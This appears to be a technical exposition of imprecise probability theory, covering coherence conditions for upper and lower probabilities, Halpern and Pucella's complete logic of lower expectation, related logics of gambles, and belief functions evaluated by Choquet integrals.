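Yet no set of measures has these upper probabilities. Such a set would have to contain a measure p that gives abc more than 3/4. Each of a, b and c is in two of the pairs ab, ac and bc, so the probabilities of the pairs under p add up to 2p(abc), which is more than 3/2. But p can give each pair at most 1/2, so they can add up to at most 3/2.

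In betting terms, upper probabilities are selling prices. A person with these prices will sell a ticket on each of ab, ac and bc for 50 cents. The three sales bring in 1.50 dollars, and they pay out 2 dollars if a, b or c occurs but nothing otherwise, the same as selling two tickets on abc for 75 cents each. Asking 85 cents for a ticket on abc is therefore incoherent. It does not expose the person to a sure loss, because none of the original four measures gives any event a probability above its price.

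### Covering a set several times

The violated rule involves three overlapping events, and rules about two events at a time do not imply it. Anger and Lembcke's condition covers all such rules. Take a list of events, on which the same event may appear more than once. The list covers a set n times if every state in the set belongs to at least n events on the list. Suppose that a list A₁, …, Aₘ covers the whole space k times and covers some event A n + k times. Then upper probabilities must satisfy

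k + nU(A) ≤ U(A₁) + … + U(Aₘ)

A function that assigns 1 to the whole space is the upper probability of some set of measures if and only if it obeys this rule for every list and every event A. The condition for lower probabilities in Huber's theorem is the dual of this one.

In the four-state example, the list is ab, bc, ac. States a, b and c each belong to two of these sets, and d belongs to none. The list therefore covers abc twice and the whole space zero times, so n = 2 and k = 0. The rule gives 2U(abc) ≤ 3/2, so U(abc) is at most 3/4.

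The complements of the three pairs are cd, ad and bd, and they give the version of the rule for lower probabilities. Together they contain d three times and every other state once, so the rule is L(cd) + L(ad) + L(bd) ≤ 1 + 2L(d). Each of these pairs has lower probability 1/2, so the left side is 1.5. The right side is also 1.5 when L(d) = 0.25, but it falls to 1.3 when L(d) = 0.15, and the rule fails.

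The earlier proof for lower probabilities, which adds up the indicators of the listed events, also shows that every upper probability obeys this rule, with the inequalities reversed.

The converse is a result about linear programmes like the one that priced Jack's third prize. Suppose we look for the largest probability that a measure can give A without exceeding the stated value of any event. By linear programming duality, the answer is the smallest value of

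(U(A₁) + … + U(Aₘ) − k) / n

over all covering lists with n at least 1. The condition ensures that none of these values is below U(A), and the list that contains only A gives U(A) itself. Some permitted measure therefore gives A exactly the stated probability. Collecting one such measure for each event produces the set. Lists with n = 0 ensure that at least one permitted measure exists. Repeated events are necessary because the programme may give them unequal weights. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3, for example, become two copies of one event and one copy of another.

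Since a list can repeat events, there are infinitely many lists even for a few states. Halpern and Pucella prove that for any finite number of states, it is enough to check finitely many of them. They consider exact covers, in which every state appears exactly as often as required. If an exact cover splits into two smaller exact covers of the same event, its inequality is the sum of the two smaller inequalities, so it is redundant. By Dickson's lemma, any infinite collection of lists includes one that contains another, and removing the smaller list leaves an exact cover. So only finitely many exact covers cannot be split. The proof gives no bound on their size, but Halpern and Pucella needed only finiteness for their formal logic, in which one axiom expresses the covering condition.

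Studený and Kratochvíl have since counted the inequalities that remain after removing every superfluous one. Their work comes from cooperative game theory, where the states are players, an event is a group of players, and its lower probability is the amount the group can demand from a shared prize. A probability measure corresponds to a division of the prize. A game is exact if, for every group, some division gives that group exactly what it demands and every other group at least what it demands. Exact games with non-negative demands and a prize of 1 are the same as lower probabilities.

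| Number of states | Inequalities needed | Types, ignoring the names of the states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 44 | 6 |
| 5 | 280 | 16 |
| 6 | 7,006 | 53 |

### Why gambles need fewer axioms

Three axioms are enough for lower expectations, however many states there are, because adding gambles or multiplying them by constants always gives another gamble. In the four-state example, the indicators of ab, bc and ac add up to twice the indicator of abc. The upper expectation of this sum is 2U(abc) by positive homogeneity and at most 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 by subadditivity, so U(abc) ≤ 3/4.

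With values only for events, we cannot take these steps one at a time. The indicators of ab and bc add up to a gamble that pays 2 on b and 1 on each of a and c. This gamble is not the indicator of any event, so it has no value, and subadditivity for events does not apply to it. Every rule that we could derive through such sums must therefore be a separate requirement, and the covering condition is the full set of these requirements.

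The same contrast appears in the bettor's theory. The definition of coherence for an arbitrary list of gambles refers to every combination of purchases and sales. When the list consists of tickets on all events, this definition becomes the covering condition. Walley can replace the general definition with three axioms because they apply to a collection that contains all sums and multiples of its gambles, but the operator must then value infinitely many gambles. A lower probability on six states has only 62 values besides the fixed 0 and 1, but checking that they are coherent takes 7,006 inequalities.

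## A formal logic built on lower expectation

Three axioms for gambles replace thousands of inequalities for events, and a list that short suits a formal logic. A formal logic has a precise language, a definition of truth for its sentences, and axioms and rules that a person or a computer can use to prove sentences. It is useful when someone has only partial information about a set of probabilities. For example, someone who knows a few bounds for a bag of marbles can prove which other bounds follow without working out the whole set of measures.

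Halpern and Pucella built a formal logic for lower expectation. They introduced it in the 2002 conference paper *Reasoning about Expectation*, and the Journal of the ACM published the version with full proofs in 2007.

### Formulas as gambles

The language starts with primitive propositions, such as "the marble is red". The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ ("and", "or" and "not") combine them into longer formulas. Two special formulas, true and false, hold in every state and in no state. Each formula φ stands for the indicator gamble of the states where φ holds, so a weighted sum of formulas is also a gamble. For example, with the propositions red and blue,

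Z = 9 red + 3 (blue ∧ ¬red) + true

pays 10 on red, 4 on blue and 1 otherwise. These are the payoffs of the gamble Z from the bag with 30 red marbles. Yellow needs no proposition of its own, because a marble that is neither red nor blue is yellow.

The symbol e(γ) denotes the value of a gamble γ. The basic statements are linear inequalities between such values,

a₁e(γ₁) + … + aₖe(γₖ) ≥ b

where the coefficients are whole numbers. Fractions cause no difficulty, since 10e(red) ≥ 3 amounts to e(red) ≥ 0.3. We can also join whole statements with "and", "or" and "not".

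The meaning of a statement depends on whether a symbol is inside or outside the e. The statement ¬(e(blue) ≥ 0.5) means that blue has a lower probability below 0.5, while e(¬blue) ≥ 0.5 means that "not blue" has a lower probability of at least 0.5. In the bag, blue has lower probability 0 and "not blue" has 0.3, so the first statement is true and the second is false.

A statement is true or false in a structure, which consists of a set of states, a set of probability measures on them, and a specification of which primitive propositions hold in each state. In a structure, e(γ) is the lower expectation of γ over the set of measures. A statement is valid if it is true in every structure. The upper expectation of γ needs no separate symbol because it equals −e(−γ).

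### The axioms

The logic has a single rule of inference, modus ponens, which lets us infer g from f and "f implies g". Its axioms include all the tautologies of ordinary propositional logic and all valid facts about linear inequalities, which Halpern and Pucella label Ineq. Four more axioms govern e:

- E5: e(γ₁) ≤ e(γ₂), if γ₂ pays at least as much as γ₁ whichever propositions are true.
- E6: e(γ₁ + γ₂) ≥ e(γ₁) + e(γ₂).
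- E7: e(aγ + b true) = a e(γ) + b, for a ≥ 0 and any b.
- E8: e(aγ + b false) = a e(γ), for a ≥ 0 and any b.

E5 is monotonicity, E6 is superadditivity, and E7 combines positive homogeneity with constant additivity. The numbering starts at 5 because E1 to E4 belong to the corresponding system for a single probability measure. Those four axioms are additivity, e(aφ) = a e(φ), e(false) = 0 and e(true) = 1.

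If e is additive, the axiom e(true) = 1 determines how to treat sure amounts, since e(γ + b true) = e(γ) + e(b true) = e(γ) + b. Without additivity, that axiom is not enough. For example, a person might value a gamble at its average when the average is positive and at twice its average when it is negative. This rule is monotone, superadditive and positively homogeneous, and it gives true the value 1 and false the value 0. But it values a sure loss of 1 dollar at −2, although the loss has expectation −1 under every probability measure. Adding a sure dollar to the loss raises its value by 2 dollars, from −2 to 0, so E7 excludes this rule.

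E8, the axiom for the impossible event, follows from E5 and E7, so we could delete it without losing any theorems, though we still need E7 for the certain event. The gamble b false pays 0 in every state, whatever b is, so aγ + b false has the same payoffs as aγ + 0 true. Applying E5 in both directions shows that the two gambles have the same value, which is a e(γ) by E7 with b = 0.

E5 depends on comparing payoffs, which involves no probabilities. For Z, it is enough to check the four ways red and blue can be true or false. Halpern and Pucella also give axioms for these comparisons. The journal version of their paper corrects an error in the conference version, which had used the laws for inequalities between numbers. One such law is that any number is at least 1/2 or at most 1/2. This fails for the gamble red, which pays 1 in some states and 0 in others.

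### Two proofs

The first theorem is e(φ) + e(¬φ) ≤ 1, for any formula φ.

1. e(φ) + e(¬φ) ≤ e(φ + ¬φ), by E6.
2. e(φ + ¬φ) = e(0φ + 1 true), by E5 in both directions, because exactly one of φ and ¬φ holds in each state and so both gambles always pay 1.
3. e(0φ + 1 true) = 0 × e(φ) + 1 = 1, by E7.
4. e(φ) + e(¬φ) ≤ 1, from lines 1 to 3 by Ineq.

By conjugacy, 1 − e(¬φ) is the upper probability of φ, so the theorem means that an event's lower probability never exceeds its upper probability. The reverse inequality cannot be proved because it fails for the bag, where e(blue) + e(¬blue) is only 0.3. In the system for a single measure, additivity turns line 1 into an equation, so e(φ) + e(¬φ) is exactly 1.

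The second theorem gives a lower bound on the value of Z for the bag. We assume only that the probability of red is 0.3, which we write as two premises, e(red) ≥ 0.3 and e(¬red) ≥ 0.7.

1. e(red) ≥ 0.3, a premise.
2. e(9 red + true) = 9e(red) + 1, by E7.
3. e(Z) ≥ e(9 red + true), by E5, because Z pays an extra 3 on blue and the same otherwise.
4. e(Z) ≥ 9 × 0.3 + 1 = 3.7, from lines 1 to 3 by Ineq.

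The other premise gives a bound on the upper expectation. The gamble −Z pays −10 on red, −4 on blue and −1 on yellow, which is always at least as much as 6(¬red) − 10 true pays. So e(−Z) is at least 6 × 0.7 − 10 = −5.8, and the upper expectation of Z is at most 5.8. Both bounds match the values we calculated earlier from the full set of measures.

These premises do not prove that e(Z) equals 3.7, however, because a bag with exactly 30 red and 70 blue marbles also satisfies them, and for that bag e(Z) is 5.8. To express that we know nothing more about the bag, we can add the premise e(red ∨ blue) ≤ 0.3, which means that there may be no blue marbles. Z never pays more than 9(red ∨ blue) + true, so E5 and E7 give e(Z) ≤ 9 × 0.3 + 1 = 3.7. The original premises give e(Z) ≥ 3.7, so e(Z) is exactly 3.7.

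### Soundness and completeness

A logic is sound if every statement it proves is valid. Soundness is easy to prove here, because lower expectations have the four properties stated in the axioms and modus ponens never leads from true statements to a false one.

A logic is complete if every valid statement has a proof. A statement is consistent if the axioms do not prove its negation. Proving completeness amounts to showing that every consistent statement is true in some structure.

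By Huber's theorem, any operator that obeys the axioms is the lower expectation of some set of measures. But the theorem requires an operator that gives a value to every gamble, and a statement in the logic restricts the values of only a few. Halpern and Pucella therefore also had to show that consistent restrictions on a few gambles always extend to an operator that obeys the axioms on every gamble.

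Logicians usually prove completeness with maximal consistent sets, which are consistent sets of statements that would become inconsistent if any other statement were added. They build a structure in which each of these sets describes one possible situation. The method fails here because some maximal consistent sets describe no possible situation. For example, such a set can contain e(γ) > 0 together with e(γ) ≤ 1/n for every positive whole number n. Any finite number of these statements can be true together. If the largest n among them is 1,000, e(γ) can be 1/1,000. A proof of a contradiction has finitely many lines and so uses only finitely many of the statements, so the whole list is consistent. Yet no real number is positive and at most 1/n for every n.

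Halpern and Pucella instead work with one statement at a time and turn it into a system of linear inequalities. For example, the statement that e(p) ≥ 0.8 and e(¬p) ≥ 0.8 becomes x ≥ 0.8 and y ≥ 0.8, where the unknowns x and y replace e(p) and e(¬p). This system has solutions, but the first theorem shows that no set of measures fits them. The system therefore has to include the restrictions that the axioms place on x and y. Because the axioms have infinitely many instances, Halpern and Pucella must find finitely many that are enough.

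It does so by looking for combinations of gambles that never pay more than a given gamble. A combination can use any non-negative amounts of the other gambles in the statement, plus or minus a sure amount. In the example, p + ¬p − true never pays more than false. By the axioms, the same relation must hold between the values, so x + y − 1 ≤ 0. For each gamble, the combinations form a region with finitely many flat faces. The region is generated by finitely many corners and extreme directions, along which it extends to infinity. The inequalities these produce imply all the others.

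The published proof has a small gap here. It assumes that for any values of the gambles, some combination has the highest total value. This fails if, for example, x and y add up to more than 1, because we can then take p + ¬p − true in any quantity, so the total value has no upper limit. The inequality x + y ≤ 1 comes from this extreme direction, not from a corner, so the argument works once the list also includes the extreme directions.

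If the enlarged system has no solution once the list is complete, Ineq and the axioms prove the negation of the statement, so the statement was not consistent. If the system has a solution, the values in it are coherent prices in the bettor's sense. Natural extension, the method used to price Jack's third prize, extends these prices to a lower expectation on all gambles. The set of measures for that lower expectation gives a structure in which the statement is true.

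This kind of completeness covers single statements and finite lists of premises, but not infinite lists. For example, the premises e(p) ≤ 1/n for every n together imply e(p) ≤ 0, but no finite proof can derive this, because any finite number of the premises still allows e(p) to be a small positive number.

### How hard it is to decide whether a statement can be true

A statement that is true in some structure is also true in a small one. Let |f| be the number of symbols in a statement f, counting each coefficient as one symbol, and let ‖f‖ be the number of binary digits in its longest coefficient. Halpern and Pucella prove that if f is satisfiable, it is satisfied by a structure with at most |f|² states and at most |f| measures, whose probabilities are fractions with a length in binary digits that grows no faster than |f|²‖f‖ + |f|² log |f|.

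The bound on measures holds because one worst measure is enough to determine the lower expectation of each gamble in f. For the bag, suppose we add to the two premises about red the statements that "red or blue" and "red or yellow" each have a lower probability of at most 0.3. A set of two measures, one with 70 yellow marbles and one with 70 blue ones, is enough to make all four statements true, although the original set contained a measure for every mix in between.

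To bound the number of states, we treat as unknowns the probabilities that each worst measure gives to each combination of true and false propositions. With 20 propositions there are more than a million combinations, but the unknowns must satisfy at most |f|² conditions. Each measure's probabilities must sum to 1, each measure must give its own gamble an expectation no higher than the other measures do, and the inequalities in f must hold. By a standard result on linear systems, if a system of r conditions has a non-negative solution, it has one with at most r unknowns above zero. So at most |f|² combinations need a positive probability, and we can drop the rest.

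Every statement that is true in some infinite structure is also true in some finite one, so the logic needs no counterpart to the continuity conditions we met earlier for infinitely many states.

Because every satisfiable formula is true in some small structure, the satisfiability problem is also in NP. This is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time polynomial in the problem's length. Here the proposed solution is a small structure, and the computer checks it by calculating each e(γ) as a minimum over at most |f| measures. The problem is also at least as hard as satisfiability in propositional logic, because a propositional formula φ is satisfiable exactly when e(φ) > 0 is. It is therefore NP-complete, as it is for propositional logic and for the corresponding logic with a single measure.

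### A logic for events alone

In their earlier logic of upper probabilities, Halpern and Pucella used statements about events only. The symbol l(φ) stands for the upper probability of φ, and the statements are again combinations of linear inequalities. Four of the axioms are simple: l(false) = 0, l(true) = 1, l(φ) ≥ 0, and equivalent formulas have equal values. The remaining axiom, L4, puts the covering condition from the last section into logical form:

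l(φ₁) + … + l(φₘ) − n l(φ) ≥ k

L4 applies whenever at least k of the formulas φ₁, …, φₘ hold in every state and at least n + k of them hold in every state where φ does. The system differs from an earlier logic of probability by Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo only in replacing additivity with L4. As with E8, some of the axioms are redundant, because l(false) = 0 and l(φ) ≥ 0 follow from l(true) = 1 and L4.

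L4 has infinitely many instances even for a single proposition. To prove this logic complete, Halpern and Pucella needed their result that finitely many instances are enough for any finite number of states.

The expectation logic needs no covering axiom, because every instance of that axiom follows from E5, E6 and E7 by the earlier argument that adds up the indicators of the listed events.

Comparing two structures shows that the expectation logic is also more expressive. Both have three states, one where only p holds, one where p and q both hold, and one where neither holds. One structure contains the first three measures in the table, and the other contains all four.

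| Measure | p only | p and q | Neither | Expectation of p + q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 5/3 |
| m₂ | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| m₃ | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| m₄ | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In both structures, every single state has lower probability 0 and every pair has lower probability 1/3. Any statement about lower or upper probabilities is therefore true in both or false in both. But e(p + q) is 2/3 with three measures and 1/3 with four, so e(p + q) > 1/2 is true in only one of them and can't be equivalent to any statement about lower or upper probabilities alone.

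The example also shows that superadditivity can be strict for comonotonic gambles. Since q holds only where p does, the two never move in opposite directions. With the first three measures, the lower expectation of p is 1/3 and that of q is 0, but that of p + q is 2/3. Different measures minimize the expectations of p and q. The minimum for p is at m₂, which gives q a probability of 1/3, and the minimum for q is at m₃, which gives p a probability of 2/3.

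Under a single probability measure, this extra expressive power disappears, because e(p + q) equals e(p) + e(q) and any statement about gambles translates into one about events. The two logics are also equally expressive for belief functions, introduced later with the example of an unreliable witness.

The statement e(blue − yellow) ≥ 0 distinguishes the two bags from the last section in the same way, since it is true only of the matched bag, while e(blue) ≥ e(yellow) is true of both.

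### Wilson and Moral's logic of gambles

According to Halpern and Pucella, only Nic Wilson and Serafín Moral had earlier tried to express properties of expectation in a logic, in 1994. *A Logic of Extended Probability* (Wilson 1999) restates their system, in which the sentences are gambles that a person accepts. The only axioms are the gambles that never lose, and the two rules of inference are the bettor's rules for multiples and sums. A probability measure satisfies a gamble if the gamble's expectation is at least 0.

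The bound for Z has a short proof in this system. The premise that red has probability at least 0.3 becomes the gamble red − 0.3. Multiplying it by 9 gives 9 red − 2.7. Adding 3(blue ∧ ¬red), which is never negative, gives Z − 3.7, so the person should be willing to buy Z for 3.7.

We translate the system into the expectation logic by writing "the person accepts X" as e(X) ≥ 0. The system's axioms and rules then follow from E5, E6 and E7. The reverse translation fails because Wilson and Moral's language has no "not" or "or". It cannot express that a person does not accept a gamble, so it has no counterpart to the premise e(red ∨ blue) ≤ 0.3, which we needed to determine Z exactly.

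As before, a gamble can follow from an infinite list of premises without having a finite proof. Suppose a person accepts the gamble 1/n − A for every n, where A is the indicator of an event. Any measure that satisfies all these gambles gives A probability 0, so it also satisfies −A, but −A has no finite proof. Wilson reports that the logic can still prove −A plus any positive amount, and that the same holds for every gamble that follows from an infinite list.

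Wilson added infinitesimal probabilities in 1999. Any particular number for the probability of a very unlikely event is arbitrary, so the theory introduces a quantity ε that is positive but smaller than every positive real number. A probability of ε satisfies the list on which the method of maximal consistent sets failed, because ε is above 0 and below 1/n for every n. The logic is still complete only for finite lists of premises. If the probability of A is at least 1 − εⁿ for every n, it must be 1, but no finite number of these premises implies this.

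One of Wilson's examples shows how proofs with infinitesimals work. Event A lies within both B and C. The probability of A given B is at most ε³, that of B given C is at most ε, and that of A given "A or not C" is at least 0.1, where ε is infinitesimal. Each condition becomes a gamble; the first, for example, becomes ε³B − A. Multiplying the first gamble by 1/ε³ and the third by 10, then adding all three, proves that the probability of A given C is at most ε⁴/(1 − 9ε³). Wilson shows that this is the best possible bound. The proof also works when ε is a small enough ordinary number. For example, ε = 0.1 gives a bound of about 0.000101.

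### Later logics

Wilson and Moral left open how to describe gambles and took the set of states as given. *A Probabilistic Logic Based on the Acceptability of Gambles* (Gillett, Scherl and Shafer, 2006) specifies both. It writes a gamble as a list of tickets, each of which pays a stated amount if a stated sentence is true. A proof can then introduce new propositions without starting over, whereas in Wilson and Moral's system each new proposition may split the existing states. Each sentence of the logic pairs a gamble with a condition, and means that the gamble is acceptable to someone who has learned that the condition is true. Two of the five rules of inference connect this conditional acceptability to a bet that the parties call off if the condition is false.

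Gillett and colleagues give the sentences two interpretations, and the same rules are complete for both. Under the first, a person accepts a gamble when a single probability measure gives it a non-negative expectation. A person who refuses a gamble must then accept the opposite gamble, because at least one of the two always has a non-negative expectation. Under the second, which uses lower previsions, a person may refuse both. The two interpretations can share the same rules because the language has no "not", so its sentences cannot express refusal.

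*A logical characterization of coherence for imprecise probabilities* (Fedel, Hosni and Montagna, 2011) starts instead from a many-valued logic, in which a sentence can have a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The paper adds an operator to this logic to represent upper probabilities and previsions, which makes the coherence of a person's prices a purely logical property.

Savić, Doder and Ognjanović (2017), in *Logics with lower and upper probability operators*, returned to events and solved the problem of infinite lists of premises. Their axiom systems are infinitary, meaning that a rule can have infinitely many premises. For example, a rule can lead from "the lower probability of p is at most 1/n", for every n, to "the lower probability of p is 0". The systems are strongly complete, meaning that every consequence of any list of premises, finite or infinite, has a proof. But proofs may be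 infinitely long, so a computer cannot simply check them line by line. The paper also gives ordinary finite axiom systems for some restricted versions of the logics. It covers both a propositional logic and a first-order one, which can express "for all" and "there exists".

In the logics so far, a statement about probabilities cannot itself have a probability. *Multi-agent Logics for Reasoning About Higher-Order Upper and Lower Probabilities* (Doder, Savić and Ognjanović, 2020) removes this restriction and gives each agent a separate set of measures. Its language can express, for example, that Ann gives a lower probability of 0.9 to the statement that Bob's upper probability of rain is at most 0.3. The axioms from 2017 remain complete for this larger language.

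## An unreliable witness

The two logics of the last section are equally expressive for belief functions, a class of lower probabilities whose values on events can determine the values of all gambles. Belief functions describe evidence that may mean less than it seems to.

Suppose a blue, green or red car drove away from an accident, and a witness reports that it was blue. We judge that there is a 0.5 chance that the witness saw the car in good light, in which case it was blue; a 0.3 chance that the witness saw it under a street lamp that makes blue and green look alike, in which case it was blue or green; and a 0.2 chance that the witness did not see it at all, in which case it could have been any of the three colours.

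The report therefore gives weight 0.5 to "blue", 0.3 to "blue or green" and 0.2 to the set of all three colours. Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, calls such an assignment a mass function. A mass function spreads a total weight of 1 over non-empty sets of states. The weight of a set is the probability that the evidence shows only that the true state is in that set. A probability measure is the special case in which all the weight lies on single states.

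In an example from Denœux, the suspects in a murder are Peter, John and Mary. A short-sighted witness, who is drunk 20 per cent of the time, reports seeing only that the murderer was a man. The set of Peter and John therefore has weight 0.8, and the set of all three suspects has weight 0.2. None of the 0.2 goes to Mary alone, because a drunk witness's report of a man is not evidence that the murderer was a woman.

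The idea comes from Dempster's 1967 paper *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*. Dempster starts with a probability measure on one space, such as the viewing conditions, and a mapping from each point of that space to a set in another, such as the colours. Glenn Shafer's 1976 book turned this into a general theory of evidence. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer names two main models for the theory, the partially reliable witness and a true message whose meaning depends on which code the sender picked at random.

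### From weights to a lower probability

The belief in an event is the total weight of the sets that lie inside it, and its plausibility is the total weight of the sets that overlap it.

| Event | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.5 | 1 |
| Green | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red | 0 | 0.2 |
| Blue or green | 0.8 | 1 |
| Blue or red | 0.5 | 1 |
| Green or red | 0 | 0.5 |

Belief is a lower probability, and plausibility is the corresponding upper probability. We can turn the mass function into a probability measure by splitting each weight among the states in its set. The 0.5 stays with blue, while we can split the 0.3 between blue and green, and the 0.2 among the three colours, in any proportions. An event always receives at least the weights of the sets inside it, and it receives exactly that much if we give every other weight to a state outside the event. The event's lowest probability is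 therefore its belief. Denœux also gives Dempster's result that splitting the weights in every possible way produces all the measures that give each event at least its belief.

Some earlier examples have the same form. The bag with 30 red marbles has weight 0.3 on "red" and 0.7 on "blue or yellow". The contamination model spreads 1 − ε over single states and puts ε on the whole space.

Not everyone interprets belief functions as bounds on a probability. Halpern notes that Shafer views them as a way of representing evidence. Smets (2000) lists five interpretations and attributes most of the confusion in the literature to calling them all Dempster–Shafer theory.

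The choice of interpretation matters when there is other information. Suppose a witness is reliable half the time and otherwise names one of the three colours at random, and that only 1 car in 100 is blue. A reliable report of "blue" then has probability 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and an unreliable one has probability 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.167. Given a report of "blue", the probability that the car is blue is only about 0.04, although the mass function from the report alone gives a belief of 0.5. The weights are the chances that the witness is reliable or unreliable, and they bound the probability of a colour only if the report does not change those chances. Someone who follows Shafer would treat the rarity of blue cars as a second piece of evidence and combine the two using the rule in Dempster's paper.

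### Two ways to calculate the expectation

Let X pay 10 dollars if the car was blue, 4 if it was green and nothing if it was red. The expected payoff is lowest when each set's weight goes entirely to the state in that set with the lowest payoff.

| Set | Weight | Worst payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Blue or green | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Any colour | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The lower expectation of X is the sum of the products, 6.2. In general, it is the sum, over all sets, of the weight of the set times the smallest payoff in it (Martin 2022, *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*).

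The second method uses only the beliefs. It is the Choquet integral, which the French mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in 1953, and it cuts the payoff into horizontal layers. The first 4 dollars arrive if the car was blue or green, which has belief 0.8. The next 6 arrive only if it was blue, which has belief 0.5. So

L(X) = 0 + 4 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.5 = 6.2

In general, if the possible payoffs are x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, the integral is

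x₁ + (x₂ − x₁) Bel(X > x₁) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁) Bel(X > xₙ₋₁)

where Bel(X > x₁) is the belief that X pays more than x₁. With a probability measure in place of Bel, this is the ordinary expectation.

The methods agree because the worst payoff in a set is the smallest payoff overall plus the layers shared by every state in the set. For "blue or green", only the first layer is shared, so the worst payoff is 4. Both methods add up the same products of weight and layer, the first set by set and the second layer by layer. Weighting the layers by plausibilities instead gives the upper expectation, 4 × 1 + 6 × 1 = 10.

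### When values add up

Let Y pay 3 dollars on blue, 3 on green and 1 on red. X and Y are comonotonic, since neither rises between two colours where the other falls. L(Y) is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. The sum X + Y pays 13, 7 and 1, so L(X + Y) is 6.5 + 2.1 + 0.2 = 8.8, which equals L(X) + L(Y) = 6.2 + 2.6.

Let V pay 6 dollars on green and nothing otherwise. X is higher on blue than on green, and V is lower, so the two are not comonotonic. L(V) is 0. The sum pays 10, 10 and 0, so L(X + V) = 8, which exceeds L(X) + L(V) by 1.8. The gap comes from the set "blue or green", where green is the worst state for X and blue is the worst for V. The sum pays at least 10 on that set, while the separate worst payoffs of X and V add up to 4. The difference is 6, and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8.

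Comonotonic gambles never rank two states in opposite orders, so every set of states contains one that is worst for both, and no such gap can arise. The rule that L(X + Y) = L(X) + L(Y) for all comonotonic X and Y is called comonotonic additivity.

With this rule, the values of events determine the values of all gambles. As the layers show, every gamble is a sure amount plus multiples of tickets on nested events. These tickets are comonotonic, so the value of the gamble is the sure amount plus the same multiples of the tickets' values. In the car example, the six beliefs in the table determine the lower expectation of every bet on the car's colour.

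The lower expectation itself has to obey the rule. The capped and matched bags share a lower probability that is a belief function, with weight 0.5 on "red or blue" and 0.5 on "red or yellow". For the gamble D, which pays 1 on blue and −1 on yellow, the Choquet integral is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5. This is the lower expectation for the capped bag but not for the matched one, which breaks the rule because the comonotonic tickets on "blue" and "red or blue" are worth more together than separately. Someone who knows only the lower probability can use the Choquet integral as a lower bound. The bound is exact only if the set contains enough of the measures that respect the lower probability to give the same minimum as all of them.

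### The extra axioms

For ordinary probability, the inclusion–exclusion rule states that P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). Belief functions satisfy it as an inequality:

Bel(A or B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A and B)

The right-hand side counts the weight of each set that lies inside A or inside B exactly once. The left-hand side also counts sets that lie inside "A or B" but inside neither A nor B. If A is "blue" and B is "green", the two sides differ by the 0.3 weight on "blue or green". Similar inequalities hold for three or more events, with the beliefs in overlaps of two events subtracted, those in overlaps of three added, and so on.

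Denœux gives Shafer's converse. Any function on events that assigns 0 to the impossible event and 1 to the certain one, and obeys these inequalities for every number of events, comes from exactly one mass function. An alternating sum of beliefs recovers the weights. The weight of "blue or green" is its belief minus the beliefs in blue and in green, which is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.3. The weight of the whole set is 1 minus the beliefs in the three pairs plus the beliefs in the three single colours, which is 1 − 1.3 + 0.5 = 0.2.

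The inequality has a version for gambles, in which the larger of the payoffs in each state replaces "or" and the smaller replaces "and". For two gambles it becomes

L(max(X, Y)) + L(min(X, Y)) ≥ L(X) + L(Y)

David Schmeidler proved in 1986 that every monotone, positively affinely homogeneous and comonotonic additive operator is the Choquet integral of some non-additive probability. A non-additive probability is any function on events that gives 0 to the impossible event, 1 to the certain event, and never less to an event than to a smaller one inside it. These axioms do not imply superadditivity. For example, the middle payoff of three, which we saw is not superadditive, is the Choquet integral of the function that gives 1 to every pair of states and 0 to every single state.

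Halpern and Pucella proved that adding the inclusion–exclusion inequality for every number of gambles leaves exactly the operators that come from belief functions. Superadditivity then follows from the axioms. They also showed that positive affine homogeneity can be weakened to the requirement that a constant gamble's expectation is that constant. Since a gamble is comonotonic with itself, positive homogeneity follows from comonotonic additivity and monotonicity, by the same steps as for ordinary expectation. A constant is comonotonic with every gamble, so constant additivity follows too.

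### Lower probabilities that are 2-monotone

The layers also give the lower expectation for 2-monotone lower probabilities, a wider class than the belief functions. A lower probability is 2-monotone if it satisfies the inclusion–exclusion inequality for every pair of events. Equivalently, adding a state to an event raises its lower probability at least as much as adding the same state to any subset of that event.

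Halpern and Pucella's earlier set of three measures shows that the class is wider. Its lower probability is 0 for each of the three states and 3/8 for each pair. The inequality for two pairs is 1 ≥ 3/8 + 3/8 − 0, which holds. For all three pairs it is 1 ≥ 9/8, which is false, and the alternating sum gives the whole space a weight of −1/8. The Choquet integral of the gamble that pays 1, 2 and 3 is 1 + 3/8 + 0 = 11/8, which is the lower expectation for the enlarged set of four measures but not for the original three.

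2-monotonicity, a condition on two events at a time, is enough to make the Choquet integral a lower expectation. Let L be 2-monotone, and consider the set of all measures that give every event at least its lower probability. This holds for each layer's event in particular, so no measure in the set gives X an expectation below the Choquet integral. To construct a measure p that reaches it, list the states from the highest payoff of X to the lowest, and give each state the amount by which it raises the lower probability of the states listed so far. Because L is 2-monotone, p is in the set. For the witness, blue receives 0.5, green 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and red 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Since p agrees with L on the layers' events, it gives X an expectation of exactly 6.2, the Choquet integral.

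The distribution p is in the set because p(A) ≥ L(A) for every event A. If we build up A one state at a time, in the same order, 2-monotonicity implies that each state raises L by no more than it did when we built the full list. The latter increase is the state's probability under p, so summing over the states in A gives p(A) ≥ L(A).

Applying the same construction to every order of the states gives all the corners of the set. Cooperative game theory calls 2-monotone functions convex games, and *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (Grabisch and Lorenzini, 2026) states this as a standard result about the divisions of a prize that no group can reject. The witness's set has four corners, because some of the six orders of the colours give the same measure.

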